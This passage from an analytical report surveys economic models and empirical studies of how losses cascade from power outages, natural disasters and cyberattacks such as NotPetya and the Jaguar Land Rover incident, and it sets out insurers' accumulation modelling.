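Sellevåg notes that collecting data on physical dependence takes an enormous effort for all but the simplest systems. In 2004, Joost Santos and Haimes therefore proposed calculating A\* from national accounts. Each entry in A\* is one sector's sales to another, divided by the seller's total output.

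In the invented economy, manufacturers produce $10 billion of goods a day and sell $180 million of them to power companies, so the entry that links manufacturing to power is 0.018 instead of 0.6. It measures how much manufacturers lose when a customer buys less, and doesn't account for the electricity they need to run their machines. With entries calculated this way, the same 10 percent shock to power costs $122 million a day instead of $1 billion. The total over three days is $366 million, below the $1 billion line.

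Leontief's model also gave $122 million when households bought less electricity, because the table-based version is the same model with each sector's loss divided by its normal output. *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) calls the table-based version a "straightforward" though potentially very relevant application of the standard model. The paper suggests considering two other input-output methods alongside it, one of which removes an industry from the table and recalculates the rest.

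A different method, the Ghosh model, follows goods from seller to buyer. It reduces the buyer's output roughly by the value of the missing input, as if a factory could replace most of its electricity with more steel or labour. The effect on manufacturers in the first round after a 10 percent power cut shows how far apart the methods are:

| What the method counts | Manufacturers' loss per day |
|---|---|
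| Lost sales to power companies | $18 million |
| Value of the missing electricity (Ghosh) | $45 million |
| Production that stops without electricity (entry of 0.6) | $600 million |

Estimates for real blackouts differ just as widely. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, studied the outages after Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022. They valued 237 million customer-hours without electricity at $43.2 million and put that figure into three models. The table-based inoperability model gave an indirect loss of $29.3 million within the United States. A combination of the Leontief and Ghosh models gave $76.5 million. A "critical input" model, which assumes that losing a given percentage of electricity stops the same percentage of all production, gave $3.78 billion, about 130 times the lowest estimate.

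The critical input model is probably closer to what happens in a factory during the first hours of a blackout, but it leaves out backup generators and all the other ways people cope. The low figure from the inoperability model covers only effects on suppliers, so it is not a cautious estimate of the harm to electricity users.

Using a demand model for a supply failure can also overstate losses. Oosterhaven and Többen (2017), in *On the sensitivity of impact estimates for fixed ratios assumptions*, object that analysts usually convert a loss of production into a fall in demand in a way that counts some losses twice. Suppose a disaster halves output in all three invented sectors. An analyst might enter a shock of 50 percent for each. But half of power's output goes to other sectors, and the model adds the fall in their purchases automatically, so it gives an inoperability of 77 percent for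 power, 66 percent for telecoms and 52 percent for manufacturing. To get 50 percent for all three, the analyst would have to enter only the lost sales to final buyers as a share of each sector's output, which is 25 percent for power, 35 percent for telecoms and 48 percent for manufacturing.

The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States provides some evidence that the model can give sensible totals. Anderson, Santos and Haimes (2007), in *A Risk-based Input-Output Methodology*, found losses of the same magnitude as other published estimates. According to Sprintson and Oughton, they used inoperabilities of 26, 20 and 7 percent for the first three days and arrived at a loss of up to $6.53 billion. However, they used information from after-the-event reports on individual sectors, which an assessor would not have when predicting an attack.

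### Substitutes and stocks

A standard input-output model with several regions assumes fixed proportions, so a factory that buys a tenth of its steel from a flooded region can't buy more from elsewhere. Oosterhaven and Többen point out an even stranger result of fixed market shares. If one industry makes 10 percent of a product and has to close, the industry that makes the other 90 percent can't sell its share either.

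Oosterhaven and Többen tested these assumptions on the German floods of 2013, using a table of 16 states. In their starting model, firms and households stay as close as they can to their old pattern of buying and selling but can switch suppliers freely. Indirect losses were then close to zero in the flooded states and about 5 to 7 percent of the direct loss in the rest of Germany. They then added the fixed proportions one at a time. Fixing the mix of inputs did not change the size of the indirect losses for the Danube flood in Bavaria, but it raised losses within three smaller, less diverse eastern states. Further restrictions increased indirect losses substantially, and they conclude that input-output models "grossly overstate" these losses.

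That conclusion rests on a comparison between models, and the starting model assumes the greatest possible flexibility. That assumption suits a flooded parts factory better than a blackout, because a carmaker can order parts from abroad but a cannery with no generator can't replace its electricity while the power is out. Substitution also increases sales for some firms, such as a rival parts maker, and a national total should include those extra sales. Models with prices account for substitution and these gains better because they let scarce goods go to the buyers who value them most.

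The original dynamic model also left out stocks of finished goods. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Barker and Santos accept that earlier versions could overestimate losses as a result. They added stocks to the model, so a damaged sector keeps supplying its customers until its stock runs out.

In one example, two sectors produce $1 million and $2 million a day. The larger loses 15 percent of its production capacity, and both recover at a rate of 0.2 a day. Without stocks of finished goods, their combined loss over 30 days is $2.15 million. If the damaged sector starts with $400,000 of stock, the loss falls to $1.64 million. The saving is larger than the value of the stock because engineers have repaired some of the damage by the time the stock runs out, and the other sector has avoided part of the disruption.

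Stocks help less with electricity, which is hard to store in large amounts. Barker and Santos suggest treating backup generators as the equivalent of stocks. In the three-sector example, a factory with two days of fuel would lose little in a one-day outage and much more in a five-day one, but a fixed entry of 0.6 gives the same percentage loss on day one as on day five.

### Short outages and large shocks

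An input-output table usually covers a year of transactions, while most blackouts last hours. Over a year, a cannery's electricity bill and output may rise and fall together, but a single outage could spoil a whole batch, or cause no loss if it happens at night. According to a review cited by Sprintson and Oughton, input-output models are more accurate for outages of several days and typically give an upper bound on losses. The Hurricane Ian results show that the estimates aren't always upper bounds, since a version that omits the effects on electricity users can give a very low figure.

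Sellevåg recommends asking infrastructure operators how badly outages of different lengths, from under two hours to over a week, would affect them, and building a separate A\* for each length. Operators' knowledge of their own needs is more accurate than a national table. But the scale that converts their answers into numbers gives an operator who expects a "complete stop" an entry of 0.5, so in the model even a total power failure would directly stop only half of that operator's service. The model could therefore underestimate the worst cascades, however well the operators understood their systems.

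Large shocks are also a problem for table-based versions, because a severe disruption changes who buys what. Researchers often limit the initial shock to 10 percent to avoid this. Sellevåg acknowledges that the method then can't properly address large-scale blackouts, but defends the model as a simple way to see effects across sectors that are otherwise hard to work out. That defence is reasonable when planners want to find important links, but it gives less support for using the model to estimate a catastrophe's losses in dollars.

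A sector average may also be wrong for a particular target. For example, a power company that supplies a region's only insulin factory counts in the table like any other seller of electricity. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* extends sector-level tables to estimate losses from incidents at individual firms, which suits cyberattacks better because attackers break into specific companies.

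Since so many inputs are uncertain, assessors need to know which ones affect the result most. In *On the Sensitivity Analysis of the IIM* (2012), a reply to comments by Haimes and colleagues, the economist Marco Percoco argues for testing how an input changes the whole distribution of results, rather than just a summary such as the variance. Even a simple test is informative for the three-sector economy. Reducing manufacturing's loss per unit of power inoperability from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the total loss from $1.0 billion to $0.56 billion a day. An assessor with time to check only one number should therefore ask manufacturers how much they could still produce without electricity.

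## Adaptation, prices and recovery in disaster economics

After a power cut, many manufacturers make up part of their lost production with extra shifts or weekend work. If manufacturers in the three-sector economy recapture 60 percent of it, their loss falls from $0.83 billion a day to $0.33 billion, and the total for all three sectors falls from $1.0 billion to $0.5 billion. The direct loss is still $0.1 billion, so the cascade multiplier drops from 10 to 5. A three-day outage would cost $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion.

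An assessor can check whether 60 percent is feasible. After three days, manufacturers would have $1.5 billion of goods to make up. Running 5 percent above normal, they would produce an extra $500 million a day and catch up in three days. Factories that already run around the clock have no spare capacity, and a cannery can't make up the output it loses when a batch of fruit rots. Economists have built several kinds of model to estimate how far people and companies can adapt, and these models often disagree.

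### Production limits and rebuilding

Hallegatte (2008), in *An adaptive regional input-output model*, added production limits and repairs to an input-output table. The result, known as ARIO, treats a disaster as a loss of capacity and a surge in orders at the same time. As Koks, Carrera and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Regional disaster impact analysis*, the calculation goes roughly like this:

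1. Calculate how much each industry can still produce with its remaining buildings, machines and workers.
2. Add the repair work to normal demand. Most of it goes to builders and manufacturers.
3. Compare those orders with what the industries can produce. If an industry can't fill them all, ration its output among customers.
4. Subtract the completed repairs from the damage, which restores some capacity, and repeat until the repairs are finished.

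Industries can also produce more than usual, up to a limit. In BoARIO, a program for running the model, this limit is 125 percent of normal output by default. The final loss is the difference between value added with the disaster and without it, summed over all time steps.

The limit on repairs helps to explain why losses can grow faster than the damage. Suppose a town's builders can do $2.5 million of repairs a day on top of their usual work, and every $4 of buildings and machines normally produces $1 of value added a year (the ratio that BoARIO uses by default). If repairs proceed at a steady rate, the damaged assets lose this much output:

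| Damage | Time to repair everything | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 100 days | $9 million |
| $500 million | 200 days | $34 million |
| $2.5 billion | 1,000 days | $856 million |

When damage doubles, twice as many assets are idle and each stays idle twice as long on average, so lost output quadruples. This happens even before shortages spread to other industries.

Hallegatte applied the model to Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Direct losses were $107 billion, and the model estimated another $42 billion of indirect losses, for a total of $149 billion, or 1.4 times the direct losses. Direct losses here are mostly damaged assets across the whole region, so this ratio isn't strictly comparable with the multiplier for a single power company. Hallegatte then simulated smaller and larger disasters in the same state. When direct losses were below about $50 billion, indirect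 losses were close to zero or negative, because rebuilding created work for undamaged businesses. When direct losses were $200 billion, less than twice Katrina's, indirect losses were also $200 billion, nearly five times Katrina's.

Hallegatte found the model consistent with the available data on Katrina, but the curve for larger disasters is an extrapolation from one storm. The results depended most on how much builders could expand and how quickly businesses adapted. Hallegatte and Przyluski add that indirect losses fall rapidly if workers, equipment and money can come from outside the region. But after a chemical explosion in Toulouse in 2001, a shortage of glaziers slowed repairs and raised costs even though glaziers came from all over France. Some households and industries can also suffer severe losses when the regional total is near zero.

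A shortage of builders is unlikely to slow recovery from most cyberattacks. A company with encrypted computers needs people who can restore its systems, and one with wrecked transformers may need replacements from a manufacturer that already has a backlog. An assessor could keep Hallegatte's method but replace the limit on construction with limits on system restoration and equipment supply. The model would then include competition for repair specialists during a wave of attacks.

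In a later version, described in *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, Hallegatte added stocks of supplies and separated goods that companies can store from those they can't, such as electricity and water. A shortage of goods that can't be stored can paralyse the whole economy, so this version is better than the original for modelling a blackout.

The original adaptive regional input-output (ARIO) model also used a fixed rebuilding rate. Issa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A refined adaptive regional input-output model*, let the rate change over time and applied the model to the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan. The rebuilding rate matters a great deal, but letting it vary requires more information about how rebuilding will go. Juhel, Delahais and Viguié (2024), in *Evaluating the robustness of the ARIO model for a local disaster*, ran many simulations of the 2021 floods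 in Germany and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of input-output table and parameters, especially if rebuilding was costly. They recommend using several recovery scenarios and tables from more than one source.

### Prices and substitutes

ARIO rations scarce goods, whereas in a computable general equilibrium model their prices rise and buyers look for substitutes. The modeller represents each industry by a company that chooses its inputs to maximise profit, and households by a consumer who tries to get the most benefit from a limited income. To simulate a disaster, the modeller removes some capital or restricts a supply. The computer then searches for new prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

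The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and electricity becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to gas, a factory reduces its use of electricity relative to gas by about 5 percent. If the elasticity is zero, the factory uses the two in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's model.

Higher prices can speed up a recovery. Hallegatte and Przyluski argue that after a hurricane, higher prices attract roofers from other regions and encourage local ones to work longer hours, but also make repairs more expensive for the victims. Prices don't balance every market after a disaster, though. Sometimes there is no house to rent or qualified roofer to hire at any price. Similarly, a cannery can't restore its grid electricity during a blackout by offering to pay double.

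Hallegatte and Przyluski therefore expect actual losses to fall between the estimates from the two kinds of model. Input-output models tend to overstate losses, as Oosterhaven and Többen also found, and general equilibrium models tend to understate them because their prices and purchases adjust too smoothly. How much a business can adapt also depends on the time scale. Within a few hours, a factory has to work with the equipment it has, while over several months it can install a generator or find a new supplier.

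### Two weeks without power in Los Angeles

Adam Rose, Gbadebo Oladosu and Shu-Yi Liao used a general equilibrium model to simulate a terrorist attack that blacked out all of Los Angeles County for two weeks. According to USC's *New Terrorist Study Analyzes Attacks on Ports and Power Grids* (2007), businesses would lose $20.5 billion if customers did not adapt, but $2.8 billion if they did, a reduction of 86 percent. Most of the reduction came from making up production after the power returned. Businesses also switched fuels, conserved electricity and generated their own.

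Hallegatte and Przyluski give a different starting figure for the same study, about $13 billion, which falls to $2.8 billion if businesses can reschedule production extensively at low cost. The figures would be consistent if the $13 billion already reflected the savings from the other ways of adapting. Those savings would then be about $7.5 billion, and rescheduling would save about another $10 billion.

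Hallegatte and Przyluski also put the initial loss of production at about $250 million, which seems to refer to the electricity itself. If so, business losses without adaptation are about 80 times the value of the missing electricity, and adaptation reduces them to about 11 times. Even at the lower, optimistic figure, most of the harm falls outside the power company.

The $2.8 billion estimate may be low. It leaves out deaths, crime, psychological trauma and some of the damage to property and infrastructure, all losses that working overtime cannot make up. It also depends on the power staying on once it returns, but an attacker who still had access to the grid could cut the supply again while factories were catching up.

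Adaptation also costs money. According to USC Price, a more recent study in *Nature Communications*, which Rose co-wrote, counts what people spend to cope with long blackouts, such as the cost of portable generators, or of hotels and meals for those who leave home. In the three-sector economy, if overtime and other extra costs were 20 cents per dollar of recaptured goods, recapturing $500 million a day would cost $100 million, leaving a net saving of $400 million.

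*Economic Consequence Analysis of Electric Power Infrastructure Disruptions* distinguishes adaptation that costs nothing from deliberate investment in backup capacity. Its two-sector general equilibrium model estimates modest welfare losses from a two-week outage in the San Francisco Bay Area. This result and the one for Los Angeles both come from models in which businesses adapt, so their agreement is not evidence that real businesses would adapt that well.

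### The same flood in different models

To see how much the choice of model matters, Koks and colleagues simulated two floods on the river Po in northern Italy and ran each through three models. They used a multi-region version of ARIO, a general equilibrium model, and a hybrid called MRIA, in which other regions can take over production from flooded companies. The results for a flood in Emilia-Romagna with a quick recovery were, in millions of euros:

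| Model | Loss in the flooded region | Loss in all of Italy | Effect on the rest of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIO | 306 | 1,178 | 872 loss |
| MRIA | 334 | 264 | 70 gain |
| General equilibrium, workers and capital stay in their region | 204 | 207 | 4 loss |
| General equilibrium, workers and capital can move | 261 | 208 | 53 gain |

The models give roughly similar results for the flooded region but different results for other regions. In ARIO, every other region loses, because companies that depend on flooded companies can't replace them. In MRIA and the more flexible version of the general equilibrium model, other regions gain customers or workers. Koks and colleagues consider losses in every region highly unlikely, but they also doubt that production could move between regions without obstacles. This is a problem for estimating second-order harm, because the results differ most on the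 effects an assessor wants to estimate.

The estimates differed most for a second flood, in Veneto. When most of the recovery came early, the national loss was €598 million in ARIO and €85 million in MRIA, a factor of seven. The timing of recovery mattered as much as the choice of model. All the simulations assumed that recovery took one year, and Koks and colleagues varied only whether most of it happened early or late. A late recovery raised MRIA's estimate from €85 million to €597 million, also a factor of seven. An assessor could therefore use the best available model and still be badly wrong by assuming the wrong recovery path.

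Output losses also depended on the type of area damaged. Each flood destroyed nearly €1.9 billion of assets, but industrial areas suffered 35 percent of the damage in Emilia-Romagna and only 15 percent in Veneto. The national loss of output from the Emilia-Romagna flood was 1.6 to 3.1 times that from the Veneto flood, depending on the model and recovery path.

Even models of the same family can produce considerably different estimates. Avelino and Dall'erba (2018), in *Comparing the economic impact of natural disasters generated by different input-output models*, applied five input-output models to the 2007 Chehalis River flood in Washington State. All five started from the same direct output loss of $26.3 million. Leontief's model gave the lowest total loss in every county, and the dynamic inoperability model gave the highest. The gap between them ranged from 69 percent in one county to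 115 percent in another, where the flood hit farming and logging businesses with many local suppliers and customers.

Avelino and Dall'erba could check only part of their calculation against records. For the worst-hit county, they estimated building damage at $151 million, close to the official $166 million. But the software counted 439 damaged structures when there were 957, so the total may have been nearly right partly by luck. There was no comparable figure for lost output. A survey found that more than 80 percent of local businesses had below-average sales two weeks after the flood and about a third still did after two months, but it did not measure the losses in dollars.

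They also calculated that repairs would bring $957 million of business to the rest of the state, far more than the flooded counties lost in output. Treating that sum as a profit for Washington would be a mistake, because it assumes that all the money for rebuilding came from outside the state, and much of the work only replaced what the water had destroyed. A report on an attack's "net economic impact" would repeat this mistake if it counted the fees of computer repair firms as a benefit.

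Newer models make different assumptions about how well companies coordinate. *Assessing the Macroeconomic Impacts of Disasters* (2025), an update of MRIA, first calculates the least rationing that production limits allow, then the least production that can meet the remaining demand. Real companies have nobody to organise them so efficiently, so the result is closer to a best case. *Quantifying Global Cyclone Losses* (2026) instead treats each industry in each region as a separate agent. It simulates the year after a cyclone and separates direct losses from those that spread through the supply network, as a cascade multiplier requires. But economists need records of what companies actually lost, rather than a new simulation, to determine which of the older models was right about Italy.

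### Measured losses in supply chains

Some of the best records come from companies that escaped a natural disaster but whose suppliers were hit. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied about 30 years of major disasters in the United States. Publicly traded American companies have to report any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, which reveals who supplies whom. Barrot and Sauvagnat counted a supplier as hit if a disaster struck the county where it was headquartered. They then compared the sales growth of its customers with that of companies whose suppliers were not hit, controlling for disasters that hit the customers directly.

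A disaster at one supplier lowered a customer's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points. Each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales at their customers, for a combined loss of $3.40. These figures measure sales, so the loss of value added is smaller. The effect disappeared when the two companies were not doing business at the time of the disaster, which suggests that missing supplies caused it rather than a general fall in demand.

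The harm was concentrated among customers of suppliers whose products were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers by their research spending, their patents and whether their goods were standardized. When a disaster hit such a supplier, its customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even though no disaster had hit them, much as a seat maker loses sales when a carmaker can't get gearboxes.

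These findings are also hard to reconcile with a model in which companies recapture most of their losses. On average, customers' sales did not later rise above normal, as they would have if companies had merely postponed them, and share prices fell by about 1 percent. The findings don't rule out recapture after short outages, because the data are quarterly. A factory that lost three days in April and made them up in May would show no loss.

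Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022), in *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks*, found that a disaster at a supplier reduced customers' sales growth by 30 percent on average, but companies that bought from many suppliers or many places suffered less. If the 30 percent is a proportional fall, growth of 10 percent would become 7 percent, which is similar to Barrot and Sauvagnat's estimate. An updated version (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2025) used 52 disasters and about 95,000 quarterly observations. Buying from several places protects well against a flood, but it would not help against a cyberattack if all the suppliers ran the same vulnerable software.

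Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, followed losses further along the chain after the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output. A credit-reporting agency's records covered about half of all Japanese companies and named their suppliers and customers, including small private companies that Barrot and Sauvagnat's main data left out. Carvalho and colleagues compared companies close to the disaster in the supply network with companies further away in it. In the following year, sales growth fell by:

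| Relation to companies in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 percentage points |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 points |
| Suppliers | 3.1 points |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 points |

Effects on more distant companies were smaller, but about three quarters of the effect on customers reached the next company down the chain. Stergiopoulos and colleagues used press reports, which would hardly have recorded such losses.

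To extend the analysis from companies to the whole country, Carvalho and colleagues put these links into a general equilibrium model. They estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the harm.

Some of the apparent cascade may have had a common cause, because the disaster also wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant and Japan lost much of its energy supply. Schnell and Weinstein attribute the long slump in Japanese industry to that energy shortage. Carvalho and colleagues regard their own explanation as complementary. They compare companies near to the disaster in the supply network with companies farther away, which helps separate the two explanations because a nationwide shortage would hurt both groups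 alike.

They also used the model to forecast losses from a major earthquake in the Tokai region, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. Over 30 years, the chance that growth falls by 0.48 percentage points in the year after such an earthquake is more than 50 percent, and the chance that it falls by up to 2.17 points is more than 10 percent. If the risk is the same every year, these chances equal about 2.3 and 0.35 percent a year. An exceedance curve for cyberattacks would need the same kind of figures, but seismologists have a long record of earthquakes, while an assessor has little history for estimating how often a new AI model will lead to a successful attack.

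### When a small sector causes a large loss

Barrot and Sauvagnat call their estimates "strikingly large" because the suppliers in their sample provide only a small share of what their customers buy. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, a small fall in a sector's productivity in an efficient economy reduces national output by the sector's sales times the percentage fall, so a small sector should matter little. In the three-sector economy, a 10 percent fall in the power sector's productivity would reduce output by 10 percent of the sector's $1 billion in daily sales, or $100 million a day. This equals the direct loss, so the multiplier would be 1.

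Baqaee and Farhi (2019) examined what happens when the shock is too large for this rule. The loss then depends on how easily buyers can replace what the sector sells, as a standard production function shows. Manufacturers in the example spend 4.5 cents on electricity for every dollar of output. If they have their normal amount of everything else, their output as a share of normal is

Y = (0.045 × E^ρ + 0.955)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

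Here E is the share of their normal electricity that they still receive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = E^0.045.) The output they lose is:

| Cut in electricity | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 4% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 29% | 86% | 90% |

For a 10 percent cut, the first three columns are almost the same, and the losses are close to what electricity's small share of costs would suggest. For a 50 percent cut, the losses range from 3 to 30 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, a cut five times as deep causes a loss nearly 40 times as large. An assessor could therefore learn little about a major attack from data on minor outages, because several elasticities would fit that data equally well.

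The size of a sector is a poor guide to the harm its failure would cause. A deep cut in a small sector's supply can cause a large loss if its customers can't replace the product, particularly if those customers produce a large share of the country's output.

Estimates of the elasticity differ. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a general equilibrium model only if customers find it very hard to replace one supplier's products with another's. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that Japanese companies could replace one input with another fairly easily, but could not easily replace purchased inputs with labour and capital. The estimates may differ partly because companies had longer to adjust in the Japanese data, which cover a year, than in the American data, which are quarterly. For a blackout that lasts hours or days, the elasticity is probably lower than either study implies.

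## What cyber incidents and insurance scenarios show about knock-on losses

Economists have measured supply-chain losses best after floods, storms and earthquakes, which damage buildings in one region. A cyberattack can stop companies on several continents within hours without damaging any buildings, so its losses could spread differently. The most detailed evidence comes from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. It entered through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for tax reporting, and spread to multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

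### NotPetya and its victims' customers

In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit. They found eight with usable supply-chain data. These companies reported a total of $1.8 billion in costs, including lost sales and the cost of restoring computers. About three quarters of that fell on the drug maker Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million).

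They then used a database of commercial relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each one with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to a victim. In their example, two American firms make medical equipment, but one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If the first firm's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, the attack on Maersk is the likely reason. The profits of linked and unlinked companies had moved in parallel before the attack, which makes the comparison more convincing.

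After the attack, the customers' annual operating profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. The median company earned about 5 percent of its assets, so the drop was roughly a quarter of a typical profit. It was 2.9 points for customers with no more than four suppliers in the victim's industry, and not measurable for those with five or more. The customers covered the shortfall with cash and bank credit, and did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had found more new suppliers than the comparison companies had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that had been attacked.

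The study found no significant loss among the victims' suppliers or the customers' own customers, but after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, about three quarters of the effect on customers passed on to those customers' own customers. NotPetya disrupted most of its victims for weeks rather than months, in a year when credit was easy to get, which may be why the losses did not spread as far.

Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. The cascade multiplier, the ratio of total loss to direct loss, is therefore 5. The journal version, *Pirates without borders* (2022), keeps the fourfold ratio.

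However, the $7.3 billion is hard to reconcile with the study's main result. It equals 1.3 percent of the customers' annual operating profit, which was about $560 billion according to the study's summary statistics. But the measured fall was 1.3 percent of *assets*, which came to about $9.1 trillion, and that would imply a loss of $118 billion a year. This figure is probably far too high, because the 1.3 points are an average that counts every company equally, while the largest quarter of the customers own four fifths of the assets. A small manufacturer that relies on one shipping company might well lose a quarter of its profit, but a very large company with dozens of suppliers would not. The study is therefore good evidence that the losses reached customers, but much weaker evidence for a multiplier of exactly 5.

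The count of victims also leaves out Ukrainian companies, private firms, hospitals and government agencies, along with everyone who depended on them. If NotPetya infected a customer's own computers and the customer never reported it, the study would count direct harm as second-order harm.

### A pipeline, a payment system and a faulty update

For some of the best-known incidents since then, the familiar figures are a poor guide to how far the losses spread. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest American pipeline for refined oil products, to halt operations for several days. The company paid the attackers $4.4 million, according to *Who Pays?*, an August 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The ransom has no particular relation to what the shutdown cost hauliers, airlines and drivers. Many filling stations ran dry partly because drivers rushed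 to fill their tanks, which is a logical interdependency. An estimate of the stations' losses would have to allow for recapture in reverse, since drivers who filled up early in a panic needed less petrol later.

Change Healthcare handles payments from American insurers to doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. When ransomware shut it down in 2024, many doctors kept treating patients without being paid. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) recounts how the government's Medicare agency paid doctors early to ease their cash-flow problems. Delayed income is easy to misreport as lost income. If an attack delays $100,000 of a clinic's income by two months and the clinic borrows that amount at 12 percent a year, it loses $2,000 in interest. Counting the delayed payments as the loss would overstate it fiftyfold. If the clinic can't borrow and has to close, the loss could exceed $100,000.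 Neither estimate includes harm to patients.

In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that grades major cyber events, calls this kind of event "shallow and broad", according to National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event*. The CMC contrasts it with the "narrow and deep" attacks on two British retailers in April 2025, which it estimated had cost £270 million to £440 million.

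A cascade multiplier works badly for a shallow, broad event because the victims share a common cause of failure. Suppose a software update stops 1,000 companies, which lose $1 million each, and their customers lose another $200 million. If the 1,000 companies count as the first systems hit, the multiplier is 1.2. If the software company counts as the first system hit and it loses $10 million, the total loss is $1.21 billion and the multiplier is 121. An assessor would do better to estimate how many companies run the software and how much each would lose.

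### Jaguar Land Rover

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) suffered a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. It shut down all its systems worldwide and restarted production in phases from 8 October, according to JLR (2025). Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the CMC estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. More than half of the loss fell on JLR and the rest on suppliers and dealers, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*, so the total loss was less than twice JLR's own, a multiplier below 2.

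The CMC's £1.9 billion figure is an estimate, whereas Crosignani and colleagues measured the effect of NotPetya. The CMC used public accounts, sales volumes and supplier data, without confirmed operational data from JLR (Plant Services, *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*, 2025). It valued the stoppage at JLR's British factories at £108 million a week, or £540 million over five weeks, and added other costs, including those of a slow restart, new computer systems and interruptions at suppliers. Based on JLR's restart after the first Covid lockdown, it also judged that production might not fully recover until January 2026. JLR (2026) reported that production was back to normal by mid-November, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

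JLR's accounts can't settle the matter because they combine the attack's effects with those of other events. In the quarter of the attack, JLR lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, according to the BBC's *Jaguar Land Rover posts heavy loss after cyber-attack*. But American tariffs and the planned end of the old Jaguar models also reduced its income, and DIGIT reports that JLR booked only £196 million as "cyber-related costs". The accounts show no obvious recapture. JLR (2026) reported in May that revenue in the first three months of 2026 was 51 percent higher than in the previous quarter but still 11 percent lower than a year earlier. Tariffs, weak sales in China and the loss of the old Jaguar models may have hidden some recapture.

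The attack on JLR hurt parts makers because JLR stopped ordering from them, whereas NotPetya hurt its victims' customers and had no significant effect on their suppliers. Someone who wants a Range Rover can wait a few weeks or buy another car, but a company that makes seats for one carmaker has nobody else to sell them to. An input-output model based on lost orders would suit the JLR attack fairly well, though it is badly suited to a blackout.

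Financial help may also have kept the multiplier down. The government put together a £1.5 billion finance package and JLR arranged £500 million for its suppliers, according to City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover*. Loans don't count as losses, and if these saved parts makers from bankruptcy, the attack would have cost more without them.

The multipliers for NotPetya and JLR depend heavily on what counts as the direct loss:

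| Attack | What counts as direct loss | Direct loss | Total loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Costs reported by eight companies | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion | 5 |
| JLR | Everything JLR lost, as the CMC estimates it | Over £950 million | £1.9 billion | Below 2 |
| JLR | Five weeks of lost production in Britain | £540 million | £1.9 billion | 3.5 |
| JLR | Costs JLR booked as cyber-related | £196 million | £1.9 billion | 9.7 |

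For JLR, an assessor should use the multiplier below 2, because only that calculation counts all of JLR's own losses as direct. Even that figure isn't strictly comparable with NotPetya's, because the NotPetya total is worldwide and adds customers' lost profits to victims' reported costs, while the CMC counts only British losses and estimates all of them with a model.

### How insurers model one event with many victims

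Insurers have become more confident about pricing everyday cyber claims, according to Leiserson, but they remain unsure about a single event that hits many clients at once. They have few years of claims to learn from. They also can't spread the risk by insuring a bank in Oslo and a bakery in Ohio if both run the same software. Insurers call this build-up of exposure accumulation, and they model it in roughly five steps:

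1. **Event.** List possible events, such as a three-day failure of a hosting company, and give each a yearly probability.
2. **Exposure.** Find out which clients depend on that company.
3. **Vulnerability.** Estimate each client's inoperability during the failure, given its backups.
4. **Financial loss.** Convert the lost output into money and apply the terms of each policy.
5. **Exceedance curve.** Simulate thousands of years of random events and rank the years by their total loss.

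Suppose 300 of an insurer's clients use the same hosting company, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing for three days. Each client normally sells $200,000 a day and would lose half of that during the outage, or $300,000 in all. Each client bears the first $50,000 of its loss, and its policy pays at most $200,000. If the host failed, the insurer would pay $60 million of the $90 million total loss. Its expected payout is $600,000 a year.

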